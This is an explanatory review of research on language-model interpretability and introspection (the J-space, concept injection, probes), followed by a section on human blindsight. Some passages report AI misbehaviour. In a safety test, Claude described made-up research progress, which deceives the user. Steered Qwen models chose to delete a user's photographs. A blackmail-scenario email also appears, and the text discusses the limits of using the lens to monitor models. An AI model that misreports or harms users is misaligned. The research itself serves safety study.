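Some questions require a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space at intermediate layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken step for a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer that fits the alternative 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

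For each unspoken concept, such as China, they then averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. This difference of averages is a probe direction of the kind that steered LLaMA best in Li and colleagues' experiments. They split each direction into a J-space part, which held about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Using 90 prompts, they swapped one concept for another along each part and counted how often the answer changed to fit the new concept.

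| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, the concept's J-space coordinates were kept at their values from an unmodified run. The drop from 28% to 6% means the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

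Most of what this probe reads therefore has little effect on the answer by itself, a mismatch like those Emneby and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues found. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment partly explains which part of a probe's direction affects the answer, at least for questions with an unspoken step.

The comparison favours the J-space to some extent, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. But it selects the direction for "China" for its effect on saying "China", and the answers that changed were different words. A more serious worry is that the direction for "France" might contain a little of "Paris", so that swapping the country would also swap the answer directly. The researchers checked this by swapping the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as expected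 if the model works out the country first and then the capital.

They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising and analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification was almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

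Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers published on 6 July, describes this intervention as deleting the J-space entirely and concludes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the result, because the intervention removed ten directions at a time and the damage varied a lot between tasks. The summary also illustrates flexible use with a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency. In the paper's larger test, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. Also at normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between number words did.

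### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The J-space can also matter when a model has to avoid saying a word. Gurnee and colleagues adapted a task that psychologists use to separate conscious from unconscious processing, in which people have to avoid giving an answer they have just been led to think of. In one example, Claude read a sentence about a trip with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and a climb up a well-known iron tower, which points to France without naming it. Claude then had to name either the country described or a different one.

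The test used 63 sentences for which Claude had at least a 0.85 probability of naming the implied concept when asked and at most a 0.15 probability of naming it when told to avoid it. The researchers then removed the J-lens direction for that concept at one of two depths.

Removing it in the later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction, which fits the idea that these layers prepare the next word. Removing it in the earlier layers (38% to 54% of the way through) barely affected naming, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to.

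The researchers had chosen sentences with low failure rates, so almost any disturbance might have raised those rates. They therefore applied an equally large change to the direction for a different concept in the same category, and this had a much smaller effect. Claude seems to need the early J-space representation to suppress the word but not to produce it. The result also complicates the link between the J-space and report, because Claude could still name France without that representation. Later layers must therefore be able to recover the concept from elsewhere in the activations.

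The lens sometimes shows a judgement that seems to have shaped the output without appearing in it. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results that claimed Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its reply ignored them and described made-up research progress. While it was reading the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Claude had recognised an attempt to manipulate it and left the results out for that reason. That is plausible, but they didn't remove those words to see whether the reply changed.

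### A set, a stream or a workspace

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. In their view, a conscious machine must make information globally available for flexible use, which they think the J-space demonstrates, and must also monitor itself, of which they see preliminary signs.

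They also list differences from the brain. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace or doesn't, with little in between, and the early draft they read hadn't shown this for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blended the input vectors of two country names. In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other.

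Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 simultaneous concepts were too many for a workspace, since human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four. A later test with lists of unrelated words found about six present at once across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers. Another difference is that the J-space has no dedicated cells, which Dehaene and Naccache consider irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious.

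Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who research consciousness and moral status in AI, are more cautious about what the experiments establish. They separate three claims of increasing strength:

- **Privileged set:** some of the model's representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example by competing for limited space and influencing what enters next.
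- **Global workspace:** the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as the theory says the brain does.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find strong support for a privileged set. They see signs of a stream, such as one step of unspoken arithmetic leading to the next, but aren't convinced, mainly because the lens picks out directions with large effects on the output. Those directions could have large effects for unrelated reasons, without sharing a mechanism.

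The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copy J-lens directions most strongly and faithfully between token positions. When they removed these heads, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed random heads. Butlin and his co-authors point out that the heads were selected by average scores, so each might carry only fragments of the J-space. The paper also offers no evidence that Claude has modules. The four commentators still accept the term "global workspace" and regard the results as evidence of access consciousness, but they remain highly uncertain whether Claude has experiences.

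The claim about a privileged set matters most for hidden knowledge, and it has the best support. If a model reports from a small part of its activations, a probe trained on the whole activation will often find information that the model can't report at that moment.

### Replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper and repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They built their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which the paper's own comparisons suggest is enough. The results were mixed:

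| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding English concepts behind non-English answers | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step |
| Planning rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

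The two-step result matters most here because it doesn't rule out that the swap simply inserts the answer. Nanda explains that "France" and "Paris" might share a direction for Frenchness, which a model could combine with a direction for "capital city" without ever working out the country. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require an intermediate step. He attributes the two failures to possible mistakes by his own team or to Qwen's weaker abilities.

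Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He finds the experiments on Claude persuasive, particularly one in which replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, turning "coming fight" into "morning light". He is less sure about the finer details of the J-space and offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. The list of replications doesn't include the swaps of line lengths and passage languages, or the test that split a probe in two, so the evidence for those comes from Claude alone.

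### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has one direction per token, so it can show only concepts that a single token can name. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, and it appeared in the lens as "black". A concept missing from the readout may therefore still be in a form that the model could report. The lens also lists words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them. At some positions, the top words make no sense to the researchers.

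Nanda's team found an example of how much the vocabulary matters. Qwen's tokeniser has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". These tokens became prominent when Qwen read puns, lines of poetry and other sentences whose genre was unclear. Pushing the activations away from them made Qwen more likely to miss a pun or stop rhyming. The team regards the result as preliminary, and suspects that English-centred models represent something similar that can't be detected through any single token.

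Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways to get around the limit. One was a template lens, which covers about 12,700 words of any length. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stopped just before the word would appear, and the researchers averaged the activations at the stopping points. They then adjusted this average for the mean and spread of activations across all the words. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens couldn't do. But a template is in effect a linear probe for "the model is about to say this word", and like other probes, it sometimes detects the coming answer in early layers instead of the step that leads to it.

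The oracle lens uses a second model, trained to propose short phrases whose templates, added together, reconstruct as much of an activation as possible, so it doesn't need a list of words in advance. In an email from a blackmail scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" from a harmless word in the sign-off. On Haiku 4.5, ten such phrases explained an average of 31% of the variation in the activations. The researchers rescaled the activations first, so this figure can't be compared directly with the J-space's 10% or less, but it does suggest that the J-space looks small partly because its vocabulary is small.

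Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't explain how information gets into the J-space. Asking a model for a line's length brings the count into the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism. They warn that a harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as line wrapping does, so they don't recommend relying on the lens alone to monitor a model.

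## Injected states that change a model's choices but not its reports

Gurnee and colleagues changed what Claude reported by editing its J-space, the small part of its activations most closely tied to words. In related experiments, researchers add a vector to a model's activations and then ask the model whether anything happened. Because they know what they added, they can check whether the model's account is correct. In most earlier cases, they had to infer from a probe what the model had encoded.

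### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to its activations while it read and answered the question.

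A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model steered towards bread starts writing about bread, and could then infer the injected concept from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

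In one failed trial, Lindsey injected a vector for "ocean", which shaped the wording of the model's denial: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### Sham runs, matched noise and text-only readers

A model can say that something changed without having any information about the change. It may say so every time, or react to any disturbance, or notice that its own answer reads oddly. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study from August, used a control for each possibility:

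- In a sham run, the model gets the same question but nothing has been altered.
- In a matched random run, the researcher adds a random vector, scaled to disturb the model's output as much as the real intervention does. A random vector of the same length usually disturbs it less.
- In the text-only condition, an unaltered copy of the model sees only the visible text, and anything it can work out from that doesn't count as a report of an internal state.

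Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether their computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is chance. The comparison across all eight models also showed no ability to detect the change, but it is less precise because it had only 508 usable pairs.

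Linear probes on the same two models' activations detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At later layers, they made no errors on 48 held-out examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such interventions, and the copy was right on all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs, with vectors it hadn't seen in training.

Neither Qwen nor Mistral reliably reported whether its activations had been altered. Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change in 95% of the altered runs it answered in a usable format and 90% of the sham runs. As in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiments, a constant answer concealed a difference between conditions, here in Qwen's stated confidence. Its confidence averaged 0.62 when Ferrara had altered the activations and 0.86 when they were unaltered, and it distinguished the two conditions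 with an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara matched the random vectors' impact to that of the real intervention only in Qwen. In Mistral, the random vectors disturbed the output about 40% more, and in the other six models Ferrara gave them unit length without matching their impact. The mismatch would be a serious flaw if any model had seemed to detect the intervention, but none did better than chance, even against sham runs.

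### What the "pain" direction is

Many of these interventions, such as setting activations to zero, have no content for a model to name. In a second study, Ferrara used a vector that does have such content, taken from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain (physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive), and five are controls, such as fear and harmless bodily sensations. They added "I feel:" to each sentence, recorded the activations, and subtracted the control average from the pain average. They then removed from the result the directions along which the control sentences varied most.

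Tagliabue and colleagues use "pain" as the name of a direction extracted from text about pain. The direction separates such text from the controls in all 25 models they tested, but that doesn't show that any model feels pain, and they leave open whether models can suffer.

"Pain" is an imprecise label even for the text the vector produces. When Ferrara (2026) added the vector to Llama-3.1-8B in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, none of the completions contained a word for physical pain. At about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues used, 9 out of 10 completions contained words of self-reproach such as "guilty" or "worthless".

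### Asking the model what changed

Ferrara states the dose as

ρ = length of the added vector / average length of an activation

so at ρ = 0.6 the vector is 60% as long as a typical activation. This is close to the dose in the original work, and Ferrara used four doses from 0.3 to 1.5.

Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop a model from denying that it has feelings. Each model answered 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added the pain direction, the sadness or fear direction, or a matched random vector. In a new turn, the model had to say whether anything had changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. It answered once with the vector added again to the earlier conversation and once with the same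 text but no vector. Ferrara did not steer the report itself in either case.

Each version of Qwen2.5-32B, with and without the adapter, had 1,440 trials under the pain direction (120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four doses), and neither named pain in any of them. In all 17,640 of its reports, the version without the adapter answered that nothing had changed, whichever vector Ferrara had added, so the choice of the word "pain" can't explain its result. The version with the adapter often reported a pattern with no emotional content, but it did so in sham runs too.

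The smaller models did little better. Only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose produced any correct reports of pain. In that combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of the same 120 when it had only the text.

A linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100% across all the models. The same kind of probe reached only 58% to 77% from the text alone. The model's activations therefore differed between the two states at the point where it begins its answer.

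Ferrara then trained a second kind of adapter to report the injected state, using 80 tasks in which the visible text was identical under every condition. On 40 new tasks, the 7B, 8B and 32B models reported the state correctly every time. This adapter seems to have learned names for particular vectors. When Ferrara trained a version on six directions and tested it on five others, Qwen2.5-7B named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time. Ferrara acknowledges that the training may have created a way of reporting the state that the original model lacked.

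The models gave all these reports after the steering had stopped, so Ferrara repeated the test with the vector active throughout the question and answer. At about the original dose, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At ρ = 1.5, many answers were no longer in a usable format, and Ferrara had another model classify them. Llama named pain in 37.8% of these reports, but under the same steering it also found pain in 38.3% of cases when judging a neutral passage by someone else. Its reports of pain therefore seem to come from the vector's effect on everything it writes. The 32B model named pain in 2.2% of trials without the adapter and 3.9% with it.

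Ferrara also measured how the log-probability of each option changed in the two smaller models, to check whether their output scores contained a report that their words did not. In Llama, adding the pain direction changed the score for "pain" by −0.01, while adding a direction for "ocean" raised the score for "ocean" by 2.22, making it about nine times as probable. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Llama's steered answers mention the ocean and may give the topic away. Still, the test shows that a badly placed threshold isn't hiding a report of pain in Llama. Ferrara didn't run this test on the 32B model.

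### What the models did instead

The vector did change the models' choices. Following Tagliabue and colleagues, Ferrara put the models in invented scenarios with two buttons, one of which would delete the user's photographs. The other turned on a desk lamp or was connected to nothing. Each figure for Qwen2.5-32B comes from 404 trials, with both button orders:

| Alternative to deleting the photographs | No vector | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random |
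|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Desk lamp, with no-denial adapter | 0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Nothing | 0% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 2.0% | 18.8% |
| Nothing, with no-denial adapter | 0.2% | 73.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The pain direction clearly has an effect of its own when the alternative is the lamp. When the other button does nothing, the sadness direction produces nearly as many deletions, and without the adapter it produces just as many. The effect also varies with button order. In another version of the task, the harmful button was described as relieving the model's pain. The 32B model without the adapter chose to delete the photographs in 92.1% of trials when that button came first and 15.8% when it came second.

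When a relief button harmed nobody, injecting the pain direction lowered the 32B model's rate of pressing it from 63.9% to 33.7%. If the direction worked like pain, it should have raised that rate, because people in pain try to make it stop. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, which fits this result better than the idea that the model is trying to escape a bad state.

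After each choice in the relief version, Ferrara asked the model what had changed. The 32B model without the adapter never named pain or reported any change under the pain direction, in 1,212 trials that included 373 harmful choices. Qwen2.5-7B named pain after 15.2% of its harmful choices when it reread the conversation without the vector, but after only 5.8% with the vector added again. The button descriptions mentioned pain, so the text gave the model a hint, which it used less often when the vector was present.

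### A denial with a signal behind it

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a similar denial hid a signal. They injected concepts such as "love" and "programming" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from the same family as Ferrara's. They added each concept's vector across layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording, then removed it and asked whether an injection had taken place. They measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling an answer.

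With a plain question, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model would nearly always have said "no". A document was then added to the prompt that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The logit lens showed a much stronger signal inside the model. With an injection, "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

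The model also had some information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and compared the number it favoured with the injected concept. They measured the match in bits, where 0 means no relation and 3.17 (log₂ 9) means the right concept every time. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05. The score was 1.66 with the best prompt, but the model still never identified "cats" or "bread".

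The results for the other prompts don't support the idea that the model needed accurate information about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, which was about 70% for the accurate description with the document. A prompt that wrongly told the model its weights had been fine-tuned reached 84% with the same document. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accompanied by meaningless filler text, also reached 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Prompts clearly have a large effect on accuracy, but nobody has explained why these ones work.

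Injection also raised the rate of "yes" answers by up to 25.8 points on questions the model already answers unreliably, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, this increase was larger than the increase for questions about injection.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different vectors, layers and prompts. Ferrara gave no model a document like this one. Ferrara trained probes on the 32B model, the closest match to the one Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, but didn't measure the probabilities behind its answers or apply the logit lens. Qwen2.5-32B failed to name pain 2,880 times under Ferrara's prompts, but another prompt might still bring out a signal.

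### Detecting a change without knowing its content

Even when a model reports an injection, researchers disagree about what this shows. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable answers but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported detecting anything in the control trials.

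Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could read the content of the injected thought, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald then started the model's earlier reply with the concept word. At every layer, this helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect an injection. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and get the content in some other way, probably because steering makes the concept's name more likely to come up.

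Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that the detection is fragile. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald discount those layers, but even at a layer they trust, steered Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that the model can pick out the injected concept, which seems to conflict with this account. The model had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so a tendency to say "love" couldn't have produced the result. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the concept may just have persisted in the activations and made the matching entry stand out, without the model recognising that it was injected.

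### Privileged access and what it leaves out

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning its report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Second, it must have a representation about its own state, such as "my activations were altered", and not merely be in that state.

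Some experiments fail the first condition. In one kind, researchers label texts according to the activations they produce in the model, show the model some of the labelled examples and ask it to label new texts. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better. The model could therefore have succeeded by reading the texts alone.

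Lindsey's test meets the first condition by design, because the input is the same with or without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that a steered model is also in an unusual state, and that it could succeed at the test by detecting only that. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often called these trials injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

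They point out that passing their harder test wouldn't prove self-knowledge either. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain length would often be right without having anything like self-knowledge. Similarly, Ferrara's reporting adapter must have used the activations, since the text was identical in every condition, but it could name almost no vectors beyond those it was trained on.

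These objections apply to positive results, so they don't weaken Ferrara's finding that untrained models fail to report the state. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. As evidence for such access, it describes a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour that did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

### How much a probe's success proves

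In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), researchers added a vector to a model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences, and the model only had to say which one. They used OLMo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe on the 32-billion-parameter version identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. So a model can learn to report some facts about an injection from pretraining alone.

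The probe also did better than chance when the model's weights were still random, identifying the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. A large vector added at one position leaves a trace at later ones because attention mixes information between positions, even in a network that has learned nothing. This weakens the inference from Ferrara's near-perfect probes. They show that the two injected vectors had different effects at the point of the report, but this is little evidence about whether the model had represented its state in a form it could use to answer.

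The gap between probe and answer also depended on where Rubin and colleagues added the vector. The fully trained model answered correctly 89.6% of the time with an injection at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6. They chose layer 0 because it gave the best answers. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation, well above Ferrara's highest dose. Ferrara tried two other layers in the 7B and 8B models and found no reports of pain beyond what the text revealed, but tested the 32B model at only one layer.

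## Blindsight and implicit perception in people

For more than a century, psychologists have described people who respond correctly to things they say they can't see. In 1898, Boris Sidis reported that people looking at cards from too far away to read them could still guess what was on them better than chance. He attributed this to a second, hidden self. Firmer evidence came in the 1970s from patients with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), an area at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes.

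### DB and GY

Each half of V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, so losing V1 on one side of the brain causes blindness in the opposite half of the visual field in both eyes. The patient DB lost V1 tissue on the right in an operation and reported seeing nothing to his left. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues published the first experiments on him, which *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises. They flashed a light in his blind field and asked him to guess where it had been, either by moving his eyes there or by pointing with a finger. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but his pointing matched it closely. He also guessed well above chance whether a figure was an X or an O, and whether a line was horizontal or vertical.

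DB said he had a "feeling" that the O was smooth and the X jagged. But the philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that DB probably didn't perceive their shapes. DB seems to have told the X from the O by the orientation of their lines. When Weiskrantz later used figures whose lines ran in similar directions, such as a triangle with straight sides and one with curved sides, DB's guesses fell to chance.

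GY, the most studied blindsight patient, was eight when a traffic accident destroyed all of his left V1 except a small part that serves the centre of vision. "I've lost all the vision to my right," he said in a documentary, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he can say almost every time which way an object in his blind field is moving.

In 1997, Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black circle in GY's blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which interval it was. A person who detects nothing will be right half the time in this two-interval forced choice. With advance notice of where the circle might appear, GY was right on 98% and 97% of trials at two positions, and reported some awareness on 65% and 62%. Even if all his mistakes fell on trials without awareness, he was right on at least 92% of those trials.

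Such abilities are common after this kind of damage. Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, tested 39 patients and found 20 who could detect a moving striped pattern in the blind field better than chance, whether or not they were aware of it. A complete lack of awareness is probably rarer. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), all eight patients reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field at least occasionally, although four did so on fewer than 10% of trials.

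Researchers distinguish two types of blindsight, which can occur in the same person. In type I, the patient discriminates stimuli correctly but reports no awareness of them at all. In type II, the patient feels that something happened but doesn't describe the feeling as seeing.

### Acting without a prompt

Patients seldom use this information unless someone asks them to. Researchers have to cajole them into guessing, as Allen-Hermanson (2010) notes in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked in 1986 that a thirsty patient would not try to reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Many researchers have taken this passivity as a sign that the vision is unconscious.

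Phillips thinks the example is fanciful, because these patients can't perceive shapes well enough to recognise a glass. A patient who isn't confident that anything is there also has no reason to reach for the glass, even if they faintly experience it.

One exception is TN, who lost V1 on both sides but walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it without help. Another is Helen, a monkey whose V1 Weiskrantz removed before any of the human cases, and who at first seemed completely blind. Nicholas Humphrey, then his student, began playing with her and offering her food for any attempt to use her eyes. Humphrey (2025) recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around a cluttered arena and pick peanuts off the floor.

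### Masked priming and two thresholds

Psychologists also look for unconscious perception in people with healthy brains. In a typical masked-priming experiment, a number appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and a jumble of shapes, the mask, immediately replaces it. Most people say they saw only the mask. A clearly visible number follows, and they press one button if it is larger than 5 and another if it is smaller. They tend to respond faster to a visible 6 after a hidden 9 than after a hidden 1, so the hidden number must have influenced them. This is called implicit perception, which means that a stimulus affects what people do although they don't report perceiving it.

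The result is interesting only if people didn't see the hidden number, and there are two ways to judge that. The subjective threshold is the point below which people say they can't see the stimulus or are only guessing. The objective threshold is the point below which they do no better than chance when forced to choose. Suppose a word appears for 50 milliseconds, and someone denies seeing it but picks it out of two options 65% of the time. The word is below the subjective threshold but above the objective one. If the same person scores 50% when the word appears for 30 milliseconds, the word is below both thresholds at that duration.

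The result of a priming experiment can depend on which threshold is used. In 1984, Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle used hidden colour words to prime people who were naming colours. The words had an effect when they were below the subjective threshold, but not when they were below the objective one.

The subjective standard depends on how willing people are to say they saw something. In experiments that Phillips cites, some people described masked words as "like an afterimage", which suggests they had a faint experience of them. The objective standard makes blindsight impossible by definition, since a patient who does better than chance counts as aware. Matthias Michel argues in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* that many common procedures are too strict in this way and could miss unconscious perception if it exists.

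Attempts to reproduce blindsight in healthy people have had mixed results. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham reported in 2006 that people identified a masked shape equally well whether the mask appeared 33 or 104 milliseconds after it, but more often reported seeing the shape at the longer delay. Critics replied that the shape fuses with the mask at the shorter delay and looks separate at the longer one, so people could work out the shape from the fused image while denying that they had seen it.

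Lau and Megan Peters later ran an experiment, described in Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, that didn't ask people what they saw. Each trial had two intervals, and only one contained a masked striped patch, tilted left or right. People guessed the tilt in both intervals and bet on the guess they trusted more. Someone with blindsight should guess the tilt correctly but bet as often on the blank interval as on the one with the patch. Peters and Lau compared people's bets with those of an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the same noisy signal, and found no significant evidence of unconscious perception.

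### Access, experience and super-blindsight

What a blindsight patient lacks depends on what "conscious" means. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, such as how red looks or how a toothache feels.

Block used the distinction to criticise a common argument that visual experience is what makes visual information available for action. The argument is based on the thirsty patient, who has no visual experience of the glass and doesn't reach for it, while a sighted person does. But the patient also lacks access, because he reveals the information only when an experimenter demands a guess. The example therefore can't show that the lack of experience explains the failure to reach.

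To separate the two, Block imagined a patient with "super-blindsight" who has learned to prompt himself, without an experimenter. When an X appears in his blind field, the knowledge that it is there comes to him, much as the solution to a problem can suddenly come to mind. He can mention it, reason from it and act on it. Yet he says there is nothing it is like to know about this X, whereas there is something it is like to see an X on his good side. He would have access consciousness of the X without phenomenal consciousness of it.

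Block didn't claim that such a person exists. GY isn't one, since even after decades of experiments he can't reliably tell which of his guesses are right. One can also object that imagining such a case doesn't show that it could happen. If it could, a correct and spontaneous report would be good evidence of access but wouldn't show whether any experience accompanied it. Most of the dispute over real blindsight concerns phenomenal consciousness, and the main evidence that patients lack it is their own reports.

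### One signal and a cautious criterion

Phillips thinks the patients do see, though in a severely degraded way, and don't report it because they need a lot of evidence before they will say "yes". In 1983, John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith made a similar criticism of the early research. Their criticism relies on signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell cases apart and how readily they say "yes".

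Suppose a person has to say whether a faint light appeared. Even on blank trials, the visual system produces activity that varies from trial to trial. The theory represents the strength of this activity on blank trials as a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The light shifts the curve to the right by an amount called d′ ("d prime"), which measures sensitivity. The person says "yes" whenever the strength exceeds a cut-off called the response criterion.

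Imagine someone who says "yes" on 30% of the trials with a light (hits) and on 5% of the blank ones (false alarms). Only 5% of the blank curve lies above the criterion, so the criterion must be 1.64 standard deviations above its mean. Since 30% of the light curve lies above the same point, the criterion is 0.52 above the mean of that curve. The distance between the two means is the difference:

d′ = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12

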